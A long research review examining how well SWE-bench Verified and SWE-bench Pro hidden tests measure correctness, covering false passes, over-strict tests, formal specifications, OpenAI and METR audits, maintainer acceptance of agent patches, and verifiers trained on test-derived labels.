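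The result depends on whether a patch agrees with the reference patch, not with the issue. According to the paper's appendix, the audit doesn't count claims about behaviour the task doesn't require, but the appendix doesn't report how many claims were set aside or any human check of the overturned patches. The 31.5% is close to PatchDiff's 29.6%, but most of the flagged patches that Wang and colleagues inspected remained uncertain. The share of passing patches that are wrong could therefore be well below 31.5%.

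The same caution applies to SWE-bench Pro. Ma and colleagues think its tests check a smaller part of the changed behaviour, which is plausible. But its patches are also about ten times as long, so an agent can differ from the developers in more ways without being wrong.

The paper's appendix states that the audit of the 425 patches has not been run, but two tables report it as complete. The statement in the appendix is probably left over from an earlier draft.

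### Does a specification help the agent?

Ma and colleagues also varied what the agent was given. The table gives the share of tasks on which its patch passed the hidden tests. Ranges span the results for the three formal languages.

| What the agent had besides the issue | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (242 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | 61.2% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% | 49.2–50.8% |
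| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% | 61.2% |
| SWE-Proof's formal specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% | 55.8–59.9% |
| The same kind of specification in structured English | 97.8% | 73.1% |

On SWE-bench Verified, giving agents a correct formal specification raised the solve rate by about ten points, to an average of 95.1%. Part of that gain comes from showing the agent where to make the change. Beyond that, the specification added 6.9 points in the main results but only 4.1 in four repeated runs with Nagini. The difference was smaller in the repeated runs because agents that knew only where to edit did better than in the main results, solving 92.3% of the tasks on average.

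English requirements raised the solve rate more than formal ones did, and on SWE-bench Pro only the English ones helped. This suggests that the gain comes from telling the agent what the code should do, whether or not a machine can check the statement. The English documents also tend to cover more, since writing another sentence takes less work than modelling another part of the program.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless argue that only formal specifications close the gap between passing tests and being correct. The average for the formal languages fell by only 0.9 points when they also required a proof and checked that the patch agreed with the proved program. Auditing the patches that agents wrote from English requirements lowered the pass rate from 97.8% to 80.0%.

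But the two groups' patches were checked differently. The English group's patches went through a search for counterexamples, while three language models judged whether the formal group's patches matched a proved program. According to the appendix, no submission with an accepted proof went through the counterexample search. Until someone runs that search on both groups' patches, the comparison can't show that patches based on formal specifications are more often correct.

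### Why agents gain nothing from their own specifications

Agents that wrote their own specification did no better than agents that wrote none, but not because the proofs were too hard. In a separate experiment, the agent had to write only a specification and a small program that satisfies it, not a patch. Nagini verified the program in at least 499 of 500 tasks in each of four runs. Three language models then audited each specification by testing its axioms on the real functions and running trial programs through the verifier. On average, only 56% of the specifications passed this audit.

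Most of the failures were specifications that were not "faithful", meaning that they covered too little of the behaviour the issue requires. This happened in 42.5% of cases. In 13.1%, the specification included requirements that a correct program would not meet, and some specifications failed in both ways. Few allowed the original bug or relied on a false axiom.

In django-16667, a visitor to a website could crash a date form by entering a year such as 1234567821345678. Django already had code to handle invalid dates, which returns the visitor's numbers as text, and the agent extended it to cover this error too:

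```python
except (ValueError, OverflowError):
    return "%s-%s-%s" % (y or 0, m or 0, d or 0)
```

The agent's specification distinguished two cases: a valid date, which the program formats, and any other date, which goes to the fallback. The verifier accepted the proof on the first attempt. But the developers had treated oversized numbers as a third case that returns `0-0-0`, and a hidden test checks for exactly that text. The agent's patch returned `1234567821345678-1-1` and failed. The developers' patch and the agent's patch both satisfy the agent's specification, so in this task only the tests revealed the difference between them.

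The agent had fixed the code first and then written a specification of its fix. This was the usual order. When an agent had to submit both a proof and a patch, it got a program through the Nagini verifier before editing the repository only 24% of the time. A specification written afterwards can easily repeat any misunderstanding already in the patch.

Agents tend to write better specifications on the tasks they pass. Ma and colleagues audited the specifications that agents wrote alongside their patches and found that 92.3% of those from failed tasks were inadequate, compared with 50.5% of those from passed tasks. Task difficulty may explain part of this gap, since a difficult task makes both the specification and the patch harder to write.

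Training an agent to produce proofs may not improve its patches either. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes agents trained on SWE-Proof to submit both a proved program and a patch. When a second, specialised model helped, the share of patches that passed the hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Without that model, the share of fully verified programs still rose, from 84.4% to 89.9%, but the patches showed no statistically significant improvement.

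### What the proof leaves open

A proof covers every input, but only the behaviour that the specification describes. In django-11179, Django should clear an object's identifier after deleting the object from the database. The Nagini specification requires the program to clear the identifier only if the deletion succeeds, and to send a single deletion command to the database. The Velvet specification contains neither requirement. Both specifications passed every check in SWE-Proof, so a program could be proved correct against the Velvet specification and still violate the Nagini one.

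Specifications in all three languages describe only the values a program computes, so they can't check changes to anything else. Of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, 22 involve such changes. In one, the developers of the web browser qutebrowser renamed six commands. The old and new code compute the same results, so no specification of those results can tell them apart, but an ordinary test can call a command by its new name.

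No proof covers the step from the proved program to the Python patch. Ma and colleagues check that step with generated inputs and audits by language models. They consider this evidence weakest for Lean and Velvet, because a model has to translate those programs into Python before they can run alongside the patch. When agents submitted both a proved program and a patch, the judging models accepted the two as equivalent in all but 24 of 4,987 cases. The agents may have translated carefully, or the judges may have been too lenient. Language models also wrote the specifications and proofs, and people inspected only some of them.

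Finally, a specification can precisely require something other than what the issue asks for. In scikit-learn-26194, a user complains that a function returns a probability threshold above 1 and suggests capping thresholds at 1. The developers instead set that first threshold to infinity, since it only marks the point at which the classifier predicts no positives. The hidden tests require infinity, so SWE-Proof's specification does too; otherwise, a program proved to meet the specification could fail the tests. An agent that followed the user's suggestion would violate the specification, while an agent given the specification would learn an answer that the issue doesn't contain. Ma and colleagues found between 11 and 37 such tasks among the 500, depending on the formal language. They therefore advise treating the solve rates of agents that received a specification as an upper bound on how much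 it helps.

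## Do hidden tests also reject correct patches?

They do. In scikit-learn-26194, for example, an agent that caps the threshold at 1, as the user suggested, fails the tests.

False rejections are harder to prove than false passes. When a patch fails a hidden test, either the patch or the test could be wrong, as Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. To decide which, someone has to compare the test's requirements with those in the issue, and most issues leave many requirements unstated.

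### How a correct patch fails

Sometimes the tests use a name that the agent has no way of knowing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives pylint-4551 as an example. Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, ignored the type hints in the code, and a user wanted the diagrams to show them. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it:

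```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention this function. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function of that name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run. The harness counts missing tests as failures, so it rejects the patch even though no test has checked the diagrams. Jimenez and colleagues tried to exclude tasks like this when they built SWE-bench, but they missed this one.

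The tests can also require an exact message, like the deprecation warning in scikit-learn-14520, or a particular structure. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a task called walinuxagent-951, in which a program's help text leaves out the option `-show-configuration`. The function `usage()` prints this text. The developers changed it to return the text as a string, and the only fail-to-pass test depends on that change:

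```python
message = usage()
assert "-show-configuration" in message
```

A patch that simply adds the option to the printed text fixes everything the user complained about, but `usage()` then returns nothing and the test fails. (A language model wrote this patch and checked the help text, and nobody reran its check independently.)

Other tests cover features that the issue didn't request. In sympy-18199, the function `nthroot_mod`, which solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, misses the solution x = 0 when `a` is divisible by `p`. The developers' pull request fixed this bug and two other issues, and also made the function work when `p` isn't prime. The task description mentions only the missing solution, but the tests cover all three issues. According to OpenAI, models often fix the described bug correctly but fail the tests for the other two issues.

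### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's screening in 2024 was meant to remove tasks whose tests reject correct patches. Three annotators reviewed each of 1,699 tasks. In 61.1% of them, at least one annotator thought the tests might reject correct patches, and OpenAI left all of those tasks out of SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026 the company published a second analysis of the benchmark, covering the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

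| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce details of the implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check functionality missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| **Any of these** | **59.4%** | **82** |

OpenAI says at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct patches. Only the tasks with narrow or wide tests clearly fit that description, and they make up 54.3% of those audited.

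None of these percentages applies to all 500 tasks. OpenAI chose these tasks because a model often failed them. Tests that reject correct patches cause such failures, so they are far more common in this sample than in the full benchmark. Wu and colleagues make the same point and add that estimating the rate for the full benchmark would require a representative sample.

If the engineers were right about the 82 tasks, at least 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed, which is more than the 5–10% error rate Epoch AI estimated earlier. Some of the other 362 tasks may also be flawed. Since o3 solved them consistently, their tests accept at least one kind of patch, but they could still reject others that are correct.

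A model can also pass an over-strict test if it memorized the answer in training. In django-14725, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its own staff had considered almost impossible. Over-strict tests therefore lower scores less for models that saw the reference patch in training.

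### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it as well. By then, the best models had gone from solving 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to solving 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit:

1. An automated filter examined the descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
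2. Coding agents investigated each of the 286 tasks several times. They could run the tests and read the repository, which helped them distinguish details that the surrounding code settles from details that a model could only guess. A researcher then made the final decision and judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731).
3. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the reference patch before they saw the filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

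OpenAI rounds these two results to "about 30%" and sorts the faults into four categories:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce implementation details that the description doesn't give. These are the "narrow" tests of the earlier audit.
- **Underspecified descriptions** leave out requirements that the tests enforce, which the earlier audit called "wide" tests.
- **Misleading descriptions** point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
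- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass.

Low-coverage tests cause false passes, and the other three faults cause false rejections. For example, one misleading description specifies the exact spacing of entries in a table of contents and gives an example that begins with one space, but the tests require two, so an agent that follows the description exactly fails.

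Models can pass some broken tasks. A model that solves 80.3% of the 731 tasks fails only 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents and the researcher judged broken, or at least 105 of the engineers' 249. Some of these tasks have low-coverage tests, which are easy to pass. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered the missing detail. So even if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can score above 70%.

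### Why audits that start from failures miss weak tests

The agents and the researcher identified low-coverage tests as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks (about 30), while the engineers chose this label for 9.4% (about 69). The engineers also gave multiple labels to more tasks, and OpenAI concludes that the agents' review undercounted overlapping faults.

Even 9.4% is probably much too low. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch in 97 of them (65%). Some of those rejections may be unjustified, and missing one edge case is a smaller fault than barely testing the feature, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 9.4% and 65%.

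The way OpenAI found the faults more likely explains much of it. When a test rejects a correct patch, the log shows an error message that mentions the missing function or the extra space, which a reviewer can compare with the description. When a test accepts a wrong patch, the log shows only passes, and nobody has a particular reason to read the patch. The filter for SWE-bench Pro used records of failed attempts, and the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks it flagged, so they could not have found weak tests in the tasks it missed.

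The February audit was even less suited to finding false passes because it left out every task that o3 solved consistently. Most tests that accept almost any patch would be in those tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the day after OpenAI's February announcement, examined 100 random tasks instead, with Claude's help. Its author calls lenient tests the most common fault, but later says the same of descriptions with needless requirements. As an example of lenient tests, users in NodeBB-a91721 should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The post depends heavily on Claude's judgement, so it is better evidence for individual cases like this one than for how common they are.

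The same sample contains a task whose tests require a bug. In Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, the developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" do the same as "is one of". They later fixed this, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the fix. These tests pass only if the program returns false for "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4", so a correct patch fails.

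Another audit, by the company Datacurve, counted individual attempts rather than tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it found that SWE-bench Pro's tests wrongly passed or failed about a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve published the audit alongside a competing benchmark, so it had an interest in the result.

### Loosening the tests and rerunning old patches

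Aggarwal and Hu searched all of SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro for over-strict tests, whether or not agents failed the tasks. On Verified, they also checked the results by running patches. Their method has four steps:

1. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the task description and the tests, but not the repository or the reference patch. Each decides whether every correct fix that a competent developer could reasonably write would pass the fail-to-pass tests. The score runs from 1 (the tests check what the description states) to 4 (the tests check how somebody wrote the fix). A task counts as over-strict if both models give it at least 3.
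2. Claude Opus 5.5 loosens the requirements that the description leaves open and keeps the rest. It can decline if it thinks that the tests are fair.
3. The loosened tests have to fail on the original program and pass with the reference patch. They also have to accept the patches that had already passed.
4. Failed patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard run again with the loosened tests. Aggarwal and Hu use only patches that had failed a fail-to-pass test without breaking any pass-to-pass test, and they call it a flip when such a patch now passes everything.

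They tested the first step on 206 tasks they had not used while writing the instructions. The two models together flagged 100 of the 112 tasks that earlier human reviews had found over-strict, and 4 of the 94 that seemed fine. These were clear cases, so the models probably make more mistakes on borderline ones.

Across the full benchmarks, they flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-bench Pro (35%). On Verified, they flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those agents had solved. An estimate based only on tasks that agents fail would therefore be much too high for the whole benchmark.

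Aggarwal and Hu ran the patches again because the flags alone don't show that the failed patches are correct. The models could simply be flagging difficult tasks. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, even if the test was fair, so as a control they used 79 tasks that neither model had flagged.

| Tasks | Instructions for loosening the tests | Tasks with loosened tests | Failed patches that now pass |
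|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Includes the two models' reasons for flagging the task | 93 of 108 | 61% of 2,186 |
| Flagged | Gives no reasons | 82 of 108 | 49% of 2,186 |
| Not flagged | Gives no reasons | 0 of 79 | 0% of 417 |
| Not flagged | Requires loosening one requirement anyway | 76 of 79 | 29% of 417 |

Claude Opus 5.5 loosened none of these tests, but the 0% is weaker evidence than it appears because the model had already judged the same tests fair in the first step and was partly repeating that judgment.

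A control in which the tests had to be loosened gives a better comparison. In it, patches flipped from fail to pass at a rate 32 points lower than on the flagged tasks (95% confidence interval 14 to 50 points). Five tasks produced 96 of the control's 120 flips, and Aggarwal and Hu read some of the flipped patches from each. In four of the five, these patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered, so loosening a fair test had let incorrect patches pass.

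Some flips on the flagged tasks are plainly false rejections. In django-11790, the username field of a login form had lost its `maxlength` attribute, which limits how much a user can type. The test requires Django to store the limit as the number 255. One patch stores it as the text `'255'`, which produces the same web page. Of the 23 patches rerun on this task, 22 flipped.

Aggarwal and Hu also list the test for Django-16667, the date form that crashed on an oversized year, as over-strict. When an agent's patch returned the visitor's numbers instead of the `0-0-0` the test expected, Ma and colleagues blamed the agent's incomplete specification. But the issue only asks for the crash to stop, and the form already returned the visitor's numbers for other invalid dates. Judged by the issue, Aggarwal and Hu have the better argument, and the agent's patch was probably correct.

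If every patch that flipped from failing to passing on a flagged task counted as a solution, the top 30 agents would each gain 33 to 60 tasks. The median gain would be 45 tasks, or nine percentage points, and all but two of the agents would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu call these gains an upper bound because a flipped patch may be wrong in a way that the loosened test no longer checks. They inspected only a small sample of the flips.

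### Too strict and too weak on the same task

A single assertion can both reject a correct patch and accept an incorrect one. The assertion in django-16667 rejects a patch that returns the visitor's numbers. On its own, it would also accept a patch that returned `0-0-0` for the oversized year in the test but crashed on every other oversized year. The assertion requires an exact output but covers very few inputs. Adding more inputs would catch the second patch, but the first would still be rejected. If each new input also required an exact output, the tests would reject even more correct patches.

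Hidden tests can reject correct patches when they are tied to the reference patch. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues had to correct the new tests for 53 of 500 tasks for this reason. In pylint-4661, the issue is a request to stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`. The developers chose the cache directory instead, and the test requires their choice. None of the top 30 agents passed, but all 30 patches passed once the test was loosened. Loosening a test also risks accepting incorrect patches. The loosened pylint test accepts `/tmp/pylint`, a location that the issue gives no reason to use.

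Wu and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how many correct patches a stronger set of tests keeps, as well as how many wrong ones it catches. They cite an experiment with SWT-Bench, a benchmark for generated tests, that used such tests to filter agents' patches. Of the patches the filter kept, 47.8% passed the benchmark's own tests, but the filter had rejected four-fifths of all the patches that would have passed those tests.

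Benchmark builders can also keep the tests and add the missing requirements to the task description, as SWE-bench Pro's builders did. This avoids the risk of accepting more wrong patches, but it changes the task, since the agent no longer has to work from the original issue. It also works only if the builders notice every hidden requirement. Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged 35% of Pro tasks, which suggests that the builders missed many.

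The size of both corrections is easiest to see for TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, an agent that both studies covered. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lower its solve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 78.8% to 62.2%. The loosened tests accept 45 patches that had failed, which would raise the original rate to 87.8%. If all the new rejections and acceptances were correct, the agent would have solved 356 tasks, or 71.2%. But nobody has run those 45 patches against stronger tests, and some would probably fail.

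## Would the project's maintainers accept the patches that pass?

Maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests, according to a 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In the study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, maintainers reviewed agents' patches as if they were ordinary pull requests ("main" is the official version of a project's code). The estimate allows for the fact that maintainers reject some human patches too.

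### How the review worked

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of pytest and one of Sphinx, a documentation tool. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches. The sample sizes for the five models add up to 265 patches that passed the hidden tests, and the other 31 appear to be failed patches that METR used for a separate check.

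Each patch went into a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix. The maintainers decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and rated the patch's progress towards being mergeable. METR didn't tell them who wrote each patch. They could still have guessed, since models' code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer may remember a fix the project once merged.

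The review differed from a normal one in two ways. Projects usually run automatic tests and style checks (continuous integration) on every pull request, but these no longer worked on such old versions of the code. METR instead told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests, which may have made them look less carefully for faults in behaviour. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones, and this favours the agents.

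### Why a raw 34% becomes 50%

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' own reference patches, chosen at random. They accepted only 68%, or 32 of the 47.

METR therefore reports acceptance as a share of this human baseline. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and maintainers accept its patch on 34 of them. They would have accepted about 68 of the human patches for the same tasks, so the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test-based solve rate needs no adjustment, because every human reference patch passes the tests.

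Most of the rejected human patches must have been close to mergeable, because the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way there on average and put about 85% of them at 80% or higher. METR concludes that the last details are partly a matter of taste, which fits older repair research, where reviewers often disagreed. A project's standards may also have changed since it merged the patch.

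The adjustment is rough. The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch by mistake.

### The size of the gap

After the adjustment, the share of tasks on which the maintainers accepted a model's patch was on average 24.2 percentage points below the model's solve rate (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points (standard error 2.2).

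These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If *p* is the solve rate and *m* is the share of tasks with an accepted patch, both in per cent, then:

```
p - m        = 34.9
p - m / 0.68 = 24.2
```

This gives a solve rate of about 58%, with an accepted patch on about 23% of tasks. The maintainers accepted about 39% of the passing patches, or 58% after the adjustment, which is slightly more than "roughly half". The adjusted share would be 73% with a baseline of 54%, and 49% with a baseline of 80%. If the maintainers also accepted one in ten unmergeable patches, the share of passing patches that were fit to merge would be about 50%.

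Some rejected patches needed little work. When METR counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to acceptable, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Nearly a third of the gap therefore came from patches that were close to acceptable.

The gap also varied between projects:

| Project | Maintainers in the study | Adjusted gap, in points | Standard error |
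|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 | 4.1 |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 | 5.2 |

Pytest may have stricter standards than the other two projects, or its reviewer may be strict, and with only one reviewer there is no way to tell which.

METR doesn't claim that the gap shows a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. All the patches came from one agent setup, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

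### Unmergeable or incorrect?

The maintainers could reject a patch for three main reasons, two of which concern correctness. "Core functionality" means the patch doesn't resolve the issue or has bugs, and "breaks other code" means it damages something else in the project. A patch that passes the tests despite either fault is a false pass. The third reason, code quality, covers patches that are too verbose or ignore the project's conventions, though they may fully resolve the issue. METR also has a category for rejections with no documented reason.

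METR gives the share of each reason for rejection only in a chart, without the numbers, so its study has no published count of false passes to compare with the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimated. The 61% of passing patches that maintainers rejected is not an error rate, because maintainers also rejected 32% of the human patches, and hardly anyone would call all of those incorrect.

The reasons patches failed changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 tasks, compared with 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its patches failed only on code quality where the older model had failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker in that area than the Anthropic models.

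Even a published count of functional failures would not be directly comparable with the results of differential testing. A maintainer may know requirements that the issue leaves out, but can easily miss a fault that shows up on one unusual input. For example, CodeStory's patch for sympy-22714 looks harmless, but its fault appears when a coordinate is imaginary and simplification is off.

### A smaller study of harder tasks

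METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) does give numbers for each kind of fault, though for very few patches. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. On average, the tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours, and the human patches changed over 500 lines, compared with about 17 lines in the later study.

The agent's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (with a margin of 19 points either way). METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks, and found none that a maintainer could have merged as it was. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and those four had these faults:

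| Fault | Passing patches affected |
|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems with code quality | 2 of 4 |

So three of the four passing patches seem to have been correct but unmergeable. One task was to add a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting emoji and other characters that a computer stores in several parts. The developers had written thorough tests for it, and METR judged the agent's version functionally identical to theirs. But it was longer, duplicated the work of an existing helper function, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems. The average for all four patches was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original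 work took.

METR counted missing tests against the agent here but not in the later study. That difference doesn't explain why none of the 15 patches was mergeable, since each had at least three of the five kinds of fault. But the reviewers were not maintainers of the two projects, and METR calls its repair times very rough. Both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and tests.

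### Would maintainers accept patches that fail?

In its main results, METR assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the hidden tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues. Only one of the 27 issues (3.7%) had a failed patch that they found valid, and correcting for this rate barely changed the results.

This seems to conflict with Aggarwal and Hu, who flagged the tests of 23% of the benchmark's tasks as over-strict, but 27 issues are so few that a true rate of almost 20% could still produce a single case. METR also took the 31 patches from a pilot and a later check rather than choosing them at random. And a maintainer's approval requires more than correctness. Maintainers rejected about six in ten of the patches that had passed, many of them over code quality, so they would probably reject many correct patches among the failures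 too.

### Is the gap growing?

Over the period the five models cover, solve rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance (standard error 5.5). METR calls this only suggestive, and that seems right. The difference falls to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release, and in scikit-learn the trend ran the other way.

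Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further, concluding from the same acceptance rates that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. Its author fitted several lines to the data, each time leaving out one model and predicting its result from the rest. A flat line had a lower prediction error than METR's rising one (0.0100 compared with 0.0129).

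Five data points can't support that conclusion. The flat line also did better than a line with a single step up in late 2024, although the author thinks such a step may well have happened, so the method may have missed a real improvement. Acceptance can also stay flat while correctness improves. This is roughly what happened between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, when more patches passed the tests but the additional ones still failed on quality.

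### Newer models

No comparable review of models released in 2026 seems to have been published. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its list of shorter publications, contained no follow-up. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, may therefore be weak evidence about current agents.

The closest substitute is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes its own coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks and listed in advance what they would require of a patch. Tests, style checks and a language model apply these criteria, so no maintainer reads the patches being scored. A patch scores zero if it fails any requirement that the maintainer marked as a "blocker", and otherwise receives a score for quality.

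In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best average score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A patch with no blocker can still lose points for style, so these scores are not acceptance rates, and the share of patches with no blocker is at least as high as the average score. The averages also don't separate patches that behave incorrectly from patches that are only badly written.

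One of the tasks shows how far apart the two can be. The agent has to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. Simplified, the difference between what the maintainer wants and what Opus 4.8 consistently writes is:

```cpp
// Required
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// Claude Opus 4.8
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr     << "Second line\n";
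```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `LOG_WARNING` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages. If a developer later sends warnings somewhere else, the second version will split the message in two. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. No test of the program's current behaviour could distinguish the two versions, and the agent's patch is arguably correct by the standard of the issue.

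### Merged patches can be wrong too

Maintainers of five projects merged 41% of the pull requests from agents and 80% of those from people in the first half of 2025, according to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026). The agents and people may have attempted different work, and these pull requests had not first passed a benchmark's hidden tests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which is based on a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests, warns that a rejection may have more to do with a project's workflow than with a fault in the patch, and that some patches were merged thanks to human help.

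A merge also doesn't establish that a patch works. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later verified fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. *Merged, Not Measured* reran 30 merged fixes for slow code. Eighteen delivered the expected gain on the main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. For 17 of the 28 fixes whose tests could be compared, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so the maintainers could not have used them to tell whether the fix worked.

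## What does a verifier learn when its labels come from weak tests?

A verifier trained on test results learns to predict whether a patch will pass the tests. If wrong patches of a certain kind usually pass, it learns to score them highly.

### How SWE-Gym's verifier works

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built a collection of 2,438 Python tasks for training agents. The tasks have the same format as SWE-bench but come from 11 other projects. The team also used them to train a verifier, in these steps:

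1. Agents attempt the tasks, and the hidden tests mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. The training set takes 1,318 successes and 1,318 failures. Some are from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest are from a smaller model that the team had trained itself.
3. A language model reads the issue, the log of the agent's work and the patch. It learns to answer YES for a success and NO for a failure.
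4. For a new attempt, the score is the probability that the model gives to YES, divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.
5. An agent attempts a new task several times, and the attempt with the highest score becomes its answer.

On SWE-bench Verified, the team's agent solved 20.6% of tasks with one attempt. With 16 attempts and the verifier choosing among them, it solved 32.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts passed on 42.8% of tasks, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible gain.

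Pan and colleagues included a task in the collection if the reference patch passed more tests than the original code. The main text of their paper doesn't report any check that the 1,318 successes were correct patches.

### Newer verifiers

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) used the same YES-or-NO method on a much larger scale, training on about 100,000 attempts. Its verifier can also read much longer logs. With the length limit of most earlier verifiers, it could have scored only 12.5% of the attempts. When it chose among 32 attempts by the model Qwen3-Coder-Max, the solve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.0% to 74.6%.

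Shum and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels are wrong. They dropped every task that no attempt had solved, because such tasks often have over-strict tests or vague descriptions, and they expect a large and varied training set to average out the remaining errors. This filter targets false rejections, and they report no check for false passes. They also mention only fail-to-pass tests as the source of the labels. If they did not use the pass-to-pass tests as well, a patch that fixed the bug but broke an old test would count as a success.

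Some verifiers from 2026 learn to reason about a patch before judging it, and wrong labels can affect this reasoning too. In *Dockerless* (2026), a stronger "teacher" model examines each patch and reaches a verdict. The verifier learns from the teacher's reasoning only where the verdict agrees with the tests. This filter removes many of the teacher's mistakes. But if the teacher notices a real fault in a passing patch, the filter discards that reasoning, and any examples left for the patch are ones where the teacher judged it correct.

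In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) had GPT-5.5 compare a passing and a failing attempt at the same issue and explain why one passed and the other failed. If the passing patch is wrong, the explanation will tend to justify a faulty repair. After this stage, the verifier was trained on a much larger set of attempts without explanations and received a reward whenever its verdict matched the test result.

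### How many of the labels are wrong?

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym using 1,854 different passing patches by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. It counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script gave a different result with the patch than with both the original program and the reference patch. In pandas-50796, for example, a passing patch ignores the `into` argument, which no hidden test checks.

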